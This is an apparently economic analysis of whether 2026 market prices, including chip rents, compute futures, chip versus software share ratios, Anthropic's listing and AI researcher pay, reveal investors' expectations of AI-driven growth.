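Every AI chip needs fast memory, and memory became scarce first. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory would reach about four times their year-earlier level for LPDDR5 and about five times for DDR5.

In response, manufacturers raised server prices by far more than the extra cost of the parts. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centers because the servers would earn too little at the higher prices. This limited the supply of new computing and pushed rents up further. Higher server prices also supported the price of old chips, since replacing them had become more expensive.

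High memory prices partly cause high chip rents, so they should not count as a second, independent signal. They reflect strong demand and inelastic supply, which can occur together whether buyers expect ten years of rapid growth or one very busy year.

### How fast buyers expect chip prices to fall

The user-cost formula can also be rearranged so that a year's rent divided by the chip's price, minus the rates of interest and wear, gives the yearly percentage fall in price that buyers seem to expect.

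In September 2026 a seller in China asked 3.4 million yuan for a server with eight H100s, while the highest rent for one in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan a month, according to *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* by SMM, a metals-market data firm that now tracks chip rents. A year's rent is 30% of the price. Assuming interest of 10% and wear of 5% a year, the expected fall in the server's price is 15% a year, half the historical trend. The rent also has to cover electricity and staff, so the true figure is lower still. SMM cautions that a single quote cannot represent the market, but its *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* reports that purchase prices of H200 servers had risen for three months in a row along with rents.

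For the newer B200, the expected fall in price depends heavily on which rent estimate is used. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) cites a retailer's quote of $600,000 for an eight-chip system, or $75,000 a chip. At SemiAnalysis's composite rent of $3.68 an hour in April, a chip that was never idle would earn about $32,000 a year, which implies an expected price fall of 28%. At Silicon Data's August rent of about $5.65, the implied fall is 51%. Each $5,000 a year in running costs lowers either figure by about seven percentage points.

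On-demand prices are a poor guide to how quickly buyers expect chips to lose value. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) compared the purchase price of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips with the rents that clouds quoted in October 2025, and found that a data center would pay for itself in about a year. If the rack earned those rents continuously, buyers would have to expect it to lose most of its value within twelve months. More likely, on-demand chips often stand idle and large customers pay far less than the quoted price.

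The formula also assumes that anyone can buy a chip at the quoted price. In a shortage many cannot, so rents can be high relative to purchase prices simply because buyers are waiting for chips. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage, which prompted speculators to hoard chips. At $3 an hour on a one-year contract, an H100 bought for $40,000 would have earned about 66% of its price in a year. That implies an expected fall of about 50% before running costs, but one-year rents later fell by only a little over 20% a year. Either buyers were too pessimistic about obsolescence, or they wanted a large return for the risk.

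### Why computing time is different from gold

The forward price of a good that people can store is mostly today's price plus interest and storage costs. If gold costs $4,000 an ounce and interest is 5%, gold for delivery in a year should cost about $4,200 plus storage. If someone offered $5,000, traders would borrow money, buy gold today and deliver it next year at a nearly certain profit. When investors start to expect a much higher gold price, today's price and the forward price rise together, so the difference between them still reflects interest and storage.

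Nobody can do this with computing, because an hour that a chip spends idle today is gone. An H100 might rent for $3 now while everyone expects $2 next year, and no trader can profit by carrying hours from one year to the next. *The Quantum Internet (Technical Version)* (2025) makes the same point about quantum computers and concludes that the price paid today for a future hour should be the future price discounted at the risk-free interest rate. A buyer who pays on delivery does not need the discount, so the forward price is

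forward price = expected future rent + risk premium

A chip is durable, and its buyer gets all its future hours of use, so its purchase price should equal the present value of its forward rents minus running costs. If forward rents for the next four years rose and chip prices did not, one of the two would be mispriced.

The risk premium in the forward price of computing can be positive or negative. Cloud companies and their lenders lose money when rents fall, so they may accept $2.70 for an hour of computing next year even if they expect the rent to be $3. AI companies worry that rents will rise and may pay $3.30. A forward contract on computing would also probably pay off in an AI boom, so investors' aversion to risk can distort its price in either direction, as it does with a chipmaker's shares.

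The reference guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* associates a rising forward curve with an expected shortage and a falling one with expected relief. That leaves out obsolescence and the risk premium. Each contract names a particular chip, and Nvidia releases a new generation every 18 to 24 months, so the H100 curve could slope down even if computing as a whole were about to become scarcer. Comparing the curves for several chips would help tell obsolescence from new supply. If next year's rents are 20% lower than today's for both the H100 and the B300, the likely reason is new supply, but if they are lower only for the H100, the reason is probably better chips.

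### The slow start of futures on chip rents

Futures contracts let people trade at forward prices on an exchange. The exchange company CME Group (2026) announced in May that it would list futures based on Silicon Data's indexes, and its rival Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) announced similar plans with Ornn nine days later. In August CME Group set a start date of 5 October for two contracts, one on the H100 and one on the B200.

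*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) explains that each contract covers 730 hours of one chip's use, about a month, and settles in cash. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 contract would be worth about $2,000. Suppose an AI company expects to need computing next year and buys a contract at $3 an hour. If the index ends at $4, the company receives $730, which covers the extra rent on one chip for a month. A data-center owner could sell the same contract to guard against a fall in rental prices.

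Under the rules of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an exchange may list a contract only if its settlement price is reliable, timely and public, and comes from a market with enough trading. Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (2026) reports that on 19 August the CFTC asked for comments on whether computing meets that standard. It might not, because companies mostly negotiate rents in private and a few large suppliers might be able to move an index to their own advantage.

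*CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chairman complained about the length of the review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. Kalshi had been taking bets on future chip rents since July.

On 21 September the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). The extension ruled out the October start. By late October the request for comment had drawn more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026).

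The CFTC then postponed its decision again, by at least 60 days, and the review of CME's contracts now runs to 8 January 2027. 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, citing the Financial Times, quotes an unnamed person familiar with the matter as saying the CFTC wanted the market to succeed from its first day and planned more meetings with the firms that compile the indexes.

Futures on chip rents opened first in Europe, on 3 December, when a trading venue supervised by Cyprus's securities regulator launched contracts for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. They settle on indexes from Compute Desk (2026), and only professional investors who join the venue can trade them. The indexes use verified deals and published prices to estimate the US rent for one year of reserved capacity, according to *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026). Nodal Exchange, a US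 competitor of CME, plans to use the same family of indexes.

Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes smaller markets elsewhere, with futures on an exchange in Bermuda and private swaps worth tens of millions of dollars. Even enthusiasts say the market may take years or decades to mature. Semafor adds that the biggest companies are doing well without a mature market and may gain from keeping prices opaque. If they stay away, futures prices will mostly reflect the views of speculators and small firms.

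### What the forward prices imply

Kalshi's contracts on B200, H200 and A100 rents extend only a year ahead, and the leading private AI companies left this rental market years ago by signing long contracts, according to *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different* (Smalera, 2026). Both facts limit what the contract prices can reveal about expected growth. A belief that growth will speed up in the 2030s would hardly affect the rent of an H200 in the summer of 2027, and the companies that may know most about future demand do not pay these rents.

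SpaceX was looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s for early 2027 and asked around $5 an hour per chip, 23% less than the $6.53 that Ornn reported for current transactions. The lower price could mean that SpaceX expects rents to fall, but it may just be a normal bulk discount, since SpaceX had until then charged small customers much more than large ones for Blackwell chips.

Rents on longer leases reflect expectations further into the future. In October 2026 a Chinese provider asked 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year lease, only 3.4% less than another quote of 87,000 yuan for a one-year lease, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*.

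A five-year rent is roughly an average of the rents expected over those years, with the later years counting for less. If rents were expected to fall by 30% a year, the five-year price should have been about 59% of the one-year price, or 51,000 yuan. The actual quotes fit a fall of about 2% a year. Taken at face value, they imply that H100s, which were already old in 2026, will earn nearly as much in 2031 as in 2026.

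There are good reasons not to take the two quotes at face value. No customer had signed the five-year lease, and the quotes came from different regions. US export controls also restrict what Chinese companies can buy, so the H100 faces less competition from better chips in China than elsewhere.

The American evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In early 2026, when other chips were very hard to find, some customers renewed H100 contracts through 2028. They evidently preferred a fixed price to the risk of having no computing power. That choice makes equal sense for a company that expects AI to transform the economy and for one that has more customers this year than it can serve.

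## Shares of chipmakers against shares of software firms

Share prices depend on a much more distant future than chip rents do. Investors who came to expect much more capable AI would have reason to pay more for shares in chipmakers and less for shares in software firms, so comparing the two is useful.

### Why the two groups should diverge

An AI company that wants more computing power has to buy chips, and only a few firms make the best ones. Since the supply of chips grows slowly, extra demand mostly raises chipmakers' prices and profits at first. Chipmakers also benefit no matter which AI company wins.

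Software firms mostly sell subscriptions. Each extra copy costs them almost nothing and customers tend to renew, so investors have been willing to pay for profits many years away. AI could reduce those later profits. Shipp (2026) notes in *Software vs. Semiconductors* that customers may use AI to write their own programs. Many software firms also charge for each user, so their sales could stall if AI slows the hiring of office workers.

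The Gordon model needs one more term to cover this. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that a rival product wipes out a firm's profits for good. Expected profits then grow more slowly, by roughly the growth rate minus that chance, and the firm's value becomes

value = profit ÷ (discount rate − growth + yearly chance of displacement)

With a discount rate of 9%, growth of 5% and no risk of displacement, the firm is worth 1/0.04, or 25 times its yearly profit. A 3% yearly chance of displacement cuts that to 1/0.07, or about 14 times, a fall of 43%. The firm's current profit is unchanged, and it still has a 74% chance of surviving the next ten years. The fall is so large because about 69% of the original value came from profits more than ten years away. If investors had expected no growth, the same risk would have cut the firm's value by only 25%.

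AI could also make software firms more valuable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman Sachs just ran some ugly numbers on the SaaSPocalypse*, reports that Goldman Sachs found a meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity in only two areas, customer support and software development. Cheaper programming cuts software firms' costs. Lichtenberg also cites economists and historians of technology who think that established firms, with their customers and private data, are better placed than newcomers to profit from AI agents.

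The table puts numbers on both cases for a firm with a yearly profit of 100, at a discount rate of 9%.

| What investors come to expect | Profit | Growth | Yearly chance of displacement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 100 | 5% | 0% | 2,500 |
| AI may displace the firm | 100 | 5% | 3% | 1,430 |
| AI cuts its costs | 120 | 5% | 0% | 3,000 |
| AI enlarges its market | 100 | 6% | 0% | 3,330 |
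| All three | 120 | 6% | 3% | 2,000 |

Profit would have to rise by 75%, or growth would have to reach 8% a year, to offset a 3% yearly chance of displacement completely, so moderate good news would not be enough. The risk varies a great deal between firms. A company whose product is mainly a convenient screen for viewing other people's data faces more risk than one that owns the data.

Chip shares can also rise relative to software shares without investors expecting faster economic growth. If AI let companies write their own programs instead of renting them, software firms would lose profits, their customers would save money and chipmakers would sell more chips, but the economy as a whole might grow hardly any faster.

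### The fall in software shares

Traders usually follow the two groups through exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. The iShares fund SOXX holds chipmakers, and another iShares fund, IGV, holds software firms. The chip-to-software ratio is the price of SOXX divided by the price of IGV.

IGV peaked near $118 in September 2025. StockCharts' *The Claude Crash* (2026) reports that it fell below $85 on 3 February 2026, down 28% from its peak, on the heaviest trading in its 25-year history, and attributes the fall to a new add-in from Anthropic. UDN's *AI行情風水輪流轉…半導體失寵 軟體股反而略勝一籌* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new tools made complex legal, sales and marketing work easier.

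Morningstar's *As Chip Stocks Sell Off, Hints of a Rotation Into Software* (2026) instead traces the scare to a Claude model that Anthropic released in late February. The fall had already begun by then, though the release may have prolonged it.

The rest of the market barely reacted, and energy, materials and consumer staples shares were all up more than 11% for the year. Investors apparently concluded that AI would take profits from one industry, but they showed little sign of changing their view of the economy as a whole.

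Chip shares, meanwhile, were rising quickly. On 23 April, a large chip fund rose 1.1% and the software fund IGV fell 5.8%, the widest one-day gap in records going back to 2011 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Shares of the business-software firm ServiceNow fell 18% that day after its results added to fears about AI, while shares of the chipmaker Texas Instruments had just had their best day since 2000 after the company forecast strong sales.

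The ratio of chip share prices to software share prices more than quadrupled between April 2025 and mid-June 2026, according to Benzinga's *Chip Stocks' Worst Month Ever Versus Software* (2026). Most of that increase must have come from chip shares, since the software fund IGV had slumped to about $77 in April 2025 and was still above that price during the February 2026 panic.

### The reversal

The Philadelphia (PHLX) index of large chip companies fell 12% in two sessions in early July as investors moved money into software (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*). By mid-July, the ratio of chip stocks to software stocks was down 20%, on course for its worst month since records began in 2001. The previous worst fall was about half that size.

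IGV had gained only about 4%, so chipmakers accounted for most of the reversal. The typical share in SOXX had lost 22%, and only Nvidia, the company most closely tied to AI, had risen.

Software shares continued to recover, and by mid-October IGV was 41% above its April level (Ehsan 2026, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*). Chip shares then fell a second time, and on 25 November the PHLX index was more than 43% below its June record (Chauhan 2026, *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce*).

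Whether chips or software did better over the year depends on the index. UDN reports that in late November, the S&P 500's chip and software sub-indexes were both slightly down for 2026, though software had fallen less. But the PHLX chip index was up 32% for the year on 4 December, even after falling 6.4% that day, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

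Part of the difference is timing, since chip shares partly recovered in between. Weighting probably matters too, because Nvidia's size lets it dominate the S&P sub-index, while the PHLX index limits the weight of its largest members. Nvidia's shares fell by 23% in the week of Anthropic's listing, their worst week since 2008, amid a scandal in which the company's chief executive temporarily lost his job.

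Returns also varied widely among software firms. *Die besten Software-Aktien 2026* (2026) compares 30 software shares from the start of the year to 4 December and finds that 21 had fallen. Intuit had lost 58%, ServiceNow 45% and Salesforce 32%, while the security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Fortinet had all more than doubled. AI gives hackers better tools, which increases the demand for protection. But the security firms gained more than 20% in the last week of that period, when a group of US technology companies urged everyone to adopt stronger encryption, so not all of their gain reflects the spread of AI.

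### What a forecast of AI progress would have to do

If the ratio mainly reflected expected AI progress, investors would have had to grow much more optimistic about AI over 14 months and then abruptly less so. Suppose they had put the yearly chance that AI would displace a software firm at 3%. By the formula, their estimate would have had to fall to about 1.6% within weeks for software shares alone to produce the 20% drop in the ratio.

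The ratio of chipmakers' share prices to software firms' fell in July, although the main AI news that month was of progress. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download and that outside evaluators ranked second in the world. Strong, cheap AI should have made software firms easier to replace, yet their shares rose. The release may have lowered chip shares, because investors wondered how many chips the world would need if top models became cheap. News of AI progress therefore seems to have raised the ratio in February and lowered it in July, which makes the ratio a poor gauge of expected progress. Nvidia's shares have not responded clearly to model releases either.

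A smaller change in expectations would explain the fall in chipmakers' shares. Analysts had not cut their forecasts of chipmakers' profits, so the whole fall came from investors paying less for each dollar of expected profit. SOXX traded at 23.8 times the next year's expected profits, down from about 28.6, assuming forecasts had not moved. In the formula, that is equivalent to lowering expected long-run growth by about 0.7 percentage points. Investors know so little about growth in the 2030s that they could easily revise their guess by that much in a month. But such a small, quick revision is hard to distinguish from a change in interest rates, risk or mood.

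### Interest rates, crowded trades and the chip cycle

Interest rates can explain why technology shares fell together, but they explain little of the gap between chips and software. In July, the chip fund SOXX traded at 23.8 times expected profits and the software fund IGV at 20 times. At those prices, raising the discount rate by one percentage point would cut the value of chip shares by about 19% and software shares by about 17%, which would lower the ratio of chip to software prices by only 3%.

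Interest rates probably mattered more in November. The minutes of the Federal Reserve's October meeting indicated that nearly all policymakers expected to tighten further, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU, SNDK, Other Chipmakers Plunge Amid AI Trade Weakness* (2026). Chipmakers may also be more vulnerable to higher rates than the formula implies, because more of their customers are borrowing to build data centers.

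Crowded trades better explain the speed of the reversal. Lichtenberg reports that by May, software made up the smallest share of hedge funds' portfolios since 2019. Mutual funds, which hold shares on behalf of ordinary savers, had their lowest allocation to software relative to the market since 2012, excluding Microsoft. Both groups had been buying chip shares. Once so many investors have made the same bet, few are left to push prices further, and when some take their profits, many may try to sell at once.

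Deutsche Bank noticed that software shares did not suffer much when chip shares did well, but outperformed when chip shares fell. Investors seemed to be using software as a refuge from chips, which would move the ratio even if nobody had changed their view of AI. UDN adds that big institutions were also selling chip shares and buying software shares in November, according to data from State Street, which holds shares on their behalf.

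A large new share offering can have a similar effect. Some investors may have sold other technology shares to buy into Anthropic's $81 billion offering. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, INTC, MU, AMD Chip Stocks Rip Higher* (2026) mentions this as an explanation for that week's wider fall.

The chip cycle is the most ordinary explanation. Shipp points out that high demand for chips has always led manufacturers to build too much capacity, after which prices fall. Sales can also drop because most buyers need new chips only when they want more computing than they already have.

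Suppose that cloud companies own 100 units of computing and want 200 next year, 300 the year after and 380 the year after that. If none of it needs replacing, they buy 100 units, then 100, then 80. Chip sales fall by 20% in the third year even though the computing they own grows by 27%. An investor who foresaw this could sell chip shares and still expect AI to speed up growth.

This fits July well, when the largest cloud companies still planned to spend much more on AI than the year before and investors were asking whether that spending could keep growing as fast. By November the concern had shifted to whether it would pay off. UBS estimated that US technology companies could have invested nearly $5 trillion in AI infrastructure by the end of 2028, and that sales of AI models and applications would have to reach at least $1.5 trillion by 2030 for an adequate return.

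Crowded trades and worries about spending growth therefore explain the July moves better than a change in expected AI progress does. The November moves are harder to explain. Chauhan lists heavy borrowing, proposed tariffs, higher inflation and the Democrats' election victory, which made a slower and costlier data-center expansion more likely. Some of these might also slow AI progress, but by limiting the supply of computing, not because the technology had disappointed.

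### Firms whose workers' tasks AI can do

Another approach is to compare firms by how much of their employees' work AI could do. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) took 19,265 tasks from a US government database of occupations. They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task takes with no loss of quality. They then used millions of public employee profiles to work out which occupations each listed firm employs, and ranked the firms by their exposure.

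"Generative AI and Firm Values" tests a portfolio that buys the fifth of firms whose workers are most exposed to generative AI and bets against the fifth whose workers are least exposed. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the portfolio earned more than 0.4% a day. Comparing only firms in the same industry gave about the same result. The gap in returns between the two groups kept growing, to more than 9% by the end of March 2023.

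Eisfeldt and colleagues have revised the paper several times, and the main result has held up. In the latest abstract, they report a gain of 5% over the two weeks. The revised paper covers 2,518 firms, and the daily gain falls from 0.45% to 0.35% after adjusting for five common influences on share returns, according to *Generative AI and Firm Values*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova.

The reason for the gain matters more here than its size. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, notes that analysts raised their forecasts of exposed firms' earnings but not of their sales. Mirova estimates that firms whose exposure was one standard deviation higher posted 8% fewer job adverts and had 0.6% lower hourly pay.

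This suggests that investors expected firms to do the same work with fewer people. That would move income from workers to shareholders without necessarily raising output. Investors who expected faster growth would probably also have raised their sales forecasts, at least across the whole economy.

The study also has weaknesses. A US inflation report and a Federal Reserve meeting came in the same two weeks, and the ranking depends on an AI model's judgment of what AI can do. ChatGPT in 2022 was much less capable than the AI agents of 2026, so investors' reaction to it is weak evidence of what they expect now.

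Industries related to information and computing were among the winners in the 2022 test. Their workers were highly exposed to AI, and investors apparently saw this as a chance to cut costs. In February 2026, after Anthropic's tools appeared, investors treated the same exposure as a threat to software firms' sales. AI that can do a firm's work for the firm can often do it for the firm's customers too.

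*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures how closely each firm's share price moves with growth in AI use, so it doesn't have to judge how exposed different tasks are to AI. Its data on AI use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Shares with the closest link to this growth went on to beat those with the weakest by 0.60% a week. Excluding weeks in which companies released leading models, the gap was still 0.34% a week.

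Retailers had the highest exposure on this measure, and health companies and makers of non-durable goods such as food had the lowest. The link between share prices and AI therefore extends beyond technology firms. It may still reflect something else that affects both retail shares and AI use, such as consumer optimism.

### Shares as insurance against AI

In Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity*, investors pay extra for AI shares as insurance. By the same reasoning, they pay less for shares of software firms, whose profits may disappear in the same event as their shareholders' jobs.

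If consumption falls by 25% after a sudden leap in AI, as Chen assumes, and risk aversion is 4, the value Pástor and Veronesi used, an extra dollar after the leap matters about 3.2 times as much to investors as one before it. If a leap has a 1% chance each year and would destroy a software firm, investors will price the firm roughly as if the chance were 3.2%. This lowers its value from 25 times profit to about 14. Investors who didn't mind risk would pay 20 times profit.

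The 43% fall in the earlier example could therefore happen when investors think displacement has only a 1% chance each year. The insurance effect would also raise the price of chip shares if chipmakers would prosper in the leap. A large gap between the two groups' share prices may partly reflect how much investors fear an outcome they think is unlikely.

Insurance normally costs its buyers money in years when nothing goes wrong. If AI shares work this way, they should earn less than other shares until the leap happens. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found instead that shares of the firms most closely tied to AI use earned more. This is evidence against Chen's account, but not strong evidence, because AI use has grown so fast in recent years that it may have repeatedly surprised investors, which would push up returns even on shares that were already expensive. The demand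 for insurance also seems unlikely to have changed enough in a few weeks to explain July.

### What the AI laboratories are worth

Until November 2026, outsiders could observe the value of AI laboratories, the companies that develop leading AI models, only when they raised money, which happened at most a few times a year. This limited their use as a measure of expectations, though they might seem a more direct one than chipmakers. When a private company raises money, it sells new shares to a few investors, and the press multiplies the price by the total number of shares to get a valuation. The buyers often also get the right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders, so the valuation can overstate what the other shares are worth.

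OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March. In early December it was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first aiming for $30 billion at no less than $1.4 trillion, according to Mint's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel shares tumble up to 14%* (2026). The $1.25 trillion valuation was 47% higher than the one in March. Between those dates, chip shares rose to an all-time high and then lost more than 40% of their value, but there is no public record of what OpenAI was worth during that time.

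Some shareholders of private AI laboratories are publicly listed, so their share prices give a rough daily signal of how investors value the laboratories. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor that owns part of OpenAI, fell by 14% in one day in late November. But SoftBank also owns much of the chip designer Arm, so its share price reflects the value of both companies.

Anthropic's listing on 19 November gave a leading AI laboratory a daily share price, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) predicts that it will become the industry's benchmark. The shares sold for $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Six days later they briefly traded at $73.85, a third below the opening price.

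Reports of the company's total value ranged from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion, partly because they used different share prices and partly because they counted the shares differently. A "fully diluted" value includes shares that employees and others may receive later. The reported figures imply about 18 billion shares on that basis, worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $2 trillion at the opening price. The $1.3 trillion figure at the first day's close probably leaves out these future shares.

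The formula gives a rough estimate of the profits investors must expect. At 25 times profit, a company worth $1.5 trillion would need to earn $60 billion a year. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was only $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, so most of its value depends on later growth. If it reached a steady state in five years, it would need about $92 billion in yearly profit by then. If there were also a 3% chance each year that a rival would displace it, it would need nearly $190 billion.

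These are large amounts for one company, but even $190 billion is less than 0.2% of the world's yearly output. Anthropic could earn that by selling useful tools to businesses in an economy that grew at its usual rate. Its sales are growing fast enough to make investors hopeful. They reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

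Anthropic's share price may also depend partly on the chip industry. The offering covered only about 5% of the fully diluted shares, so a small part of the company's owners set the price for the rest. Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, several of which sell it chips or computing. The Korea Times puts Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, well above the $518 billion in its October filing. Its suppliers therefore have reasons to buy its shares that other investors do not.

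Now that an AI laboratory is listed, its shares can be compared with those of chipmakers. Moran quotes the fund manager Gavin Ezekowitz, who thinks chip shares may be weak because investors are moving from companies that provide computing to companies that make something valuable with it. Ezekowitz also expects Anthropic to capture much of that value.

On 4 December, after a report that OpenAI was missing its sales targets, the PHLX index fell by 6.4% and Anthropic's shares rose by 4.1%. Investors may have thought that OpenAI's customers were going to Anthropic, since general pessimism about AI would presumably have lowered both. However, part of the fall in chip shares came from Nvidia, which was reportedly about to delay its quarterly accounts.

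## Pay for people with AI skills

A wage mostly pays for current work, so a company that expects an engineer to be twice as valuable in 2031 can wait until 2031 to double her pay. Pay rises ahead of expected growth only in the few markets where waiting is risky.

### When employers pay ahead

A company that expects to need 500 experienced AI researchers in 2031 competes with its rivals to hire them before the extra work exists, partly because it can't train them in a few months.

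The economist Austan Goolsbee studied a similar market in 1998. Salaries make up most research spending, and the number of scientists changes slowly. So when the US government spent more on research, much of the money went into higher pay for existing scientists, especially physicists and aeronautical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the money bought were 30% to 50% too high.

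If AI companies raise their research payrolls by 50% but can find only 10% more researchers, average pay rises by 36%. Pay in such a market reflects expectations only as far ahead as the companies' own investment plans extend.

Researchers also take know-how with them when they leave. Suppose a researcher adds $5 million a year to her employer's profits, and her departure would let a rival catch up six months sooner, costing her employer $40 million. Paying her up to $45 million for the year is then better than losing her. *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that companies set top researchers' pay this way. It also argues that the extra pay goes to people working on the current bottleneck and will move elsewhere when the bottleneck does.

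A race for a future market has a similar effect. If the winner's profits would have a present value of $500 billion, someone who raises a company's chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $50 million to that company. This is true whether or not the company expects the economy to grow faster.

### Why the premium should fade

High pay attracts newcomers to a field. In *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen found that US students' decisions to study engineering are highly sensitive to career prospects, and that students consider future demand as well as current salaries.

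The value of a pay premium to students depends heavily on how long they expect it to last. At a 5% discount rate, an extra $16,000 a year over a 40-year career is worth about $275,000 at graduation. If the premium lasts only five years, it is worth about $69,000, which may not cover the cost of a longer or harder degree.

AI could also end the premium by doing the specialists' own work. Researchers' pay would probably rise while AI made each of them more productive, then fall once companies no longer needed most of them. If AI came to do most AI research, growth might speed up while researchers' pay fell.

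### Offers to leading researchers

Very few people have built and trained a leading AI model. The recruiter Aaron Sines puts the number at 1,000 worldwide, or 2,000 at most, according to the Korean newspaper report *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다* (Segye Ilbo, 2026). A headhunter quoted in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* thinks only about 200 people in China could lead a large training run.

Meta made the best-known offers in mid-2025, while setting up a new research laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A co-founder of Anthropic confirmed that Meta was making such offers and called them cheap compared with the value at stake. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved, also said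 he had not received one. Segye Ilbo reports a package worth more than $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's AI model team.

Company accounts are firmer evidence than reported offers. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £87 million on salaries and £168 million on shares for an average of 110 employees in 2025, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. Including pensions, the average was about £2.3 million per employee, 109% more than in 2024. That average includes sales and policy staff, who probably earn much less than the researchers.

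Shares made up about two-thirds of the total, so some of the increase may reflect a rise in the value of OpenAI's shares. If so, the increase is partly the same signal as share prices.

Pay in China rose quickly too. Wallstreetcn quotes a researcher who says that 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000) is now the least an ordinary AI researcher will accept, up from 1 million the year before. A few people on each company's model team earn more than 100 million yuan. A graduate who joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said his 6 million yuan package combined cash, a bonus, options on ByteDance shares and shares linked to its chatbot.

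ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts pay for top specialists much lower, at 20 million yuan. Both reports rely partly on recruiters, who benefit from high pay, so the exact figures are uncertain. The competition has also spread to the United States. According to World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*, ByteDance's model team tries to offer 50% more than OpenAI or Anthropic when competing with them for a candidate.

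The cost of computing can explain much of this pay, even if employers have no beliefs about growth in the 2030s. One full training experiment on a large model can cost more than 100 million yuan, so a researcher who prevents a single failed run may save her employer more than it pays her. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing would save $100 million a year if one person made it 1% more efficient, and the same improvement would save more as the budget grew.

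Pay at this level therefore depends on whether companies still have money to spend. Huxiu reports that the four largest cloud companies planned to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, and that Amazon's investment was about to exceed the cash its business generates. If lenders became more cautious, pay offers could shrink even if expectations for AI stayed the same.

High pay has not stopped researchers from leaving. By one count, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model team over a year, and about 30 of them joined its rival Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews. Each move spreads know-how to another company and makes it less scarce, which should eventually lower the pay premium.

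### The premium in ordinary jobs

Many more jobs ask for some AI skill, from machine learning to using ChatGPT. Estimates of the wage premium for these skills range from about 1% to more than 60%, although most of them use the same database of online job adverts, collected by the data firm Lightcast.

The most widely quoted figure comes from the consulting firm PwC. Its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) puts the premium at 62%, up from 57% a year earlier. PwC compares the average advertised pay of all jobs in an industry that mention an AI skill with the average for all other jobs in that industry, without adjusting for education, experience, location or even occupation. The report illustrates the premium with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills, but the calculation doesn't compare people in the same occupation.

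This can produce a large premium where none exists. Suppose a retailer advertises 90 shop jobs at $35,000 and 10 software jobs at $90,000. It asks for AI skills in one shop job and five software jobs, and pays nothing extra for them in either group. Those six jobs pay about $80,800 on average and the other 94 pay about $37,900, so the measured premium is 113%. PwC's figure is 118% for consumer industries, which include retail, and 16% for government and public services.

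The wage premium for AI skills that PwC reports has also risen too abruptly to be the price of a skill. It rose from 25% to 56% in a year, according to PwC (2025). PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026) reports that the British premium rose from 11% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Changes in which jobs mention AI are a more likely cause than employers tripling the extra pay they offer for AI skills.

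Lightcast's *Beyond The Buzz* (2025) found a smaller gap in US adverts from 2024. Adverts that mentioned at least one AI skill offered 28% more than adverts that mentioned none, or about $18,000 more a year, and adverts that mentioned two or more offered 43% more. This too compares averages. The gap probably differs from PwC's because PwC covers 27 countries and averages the gaps within 16 industries.

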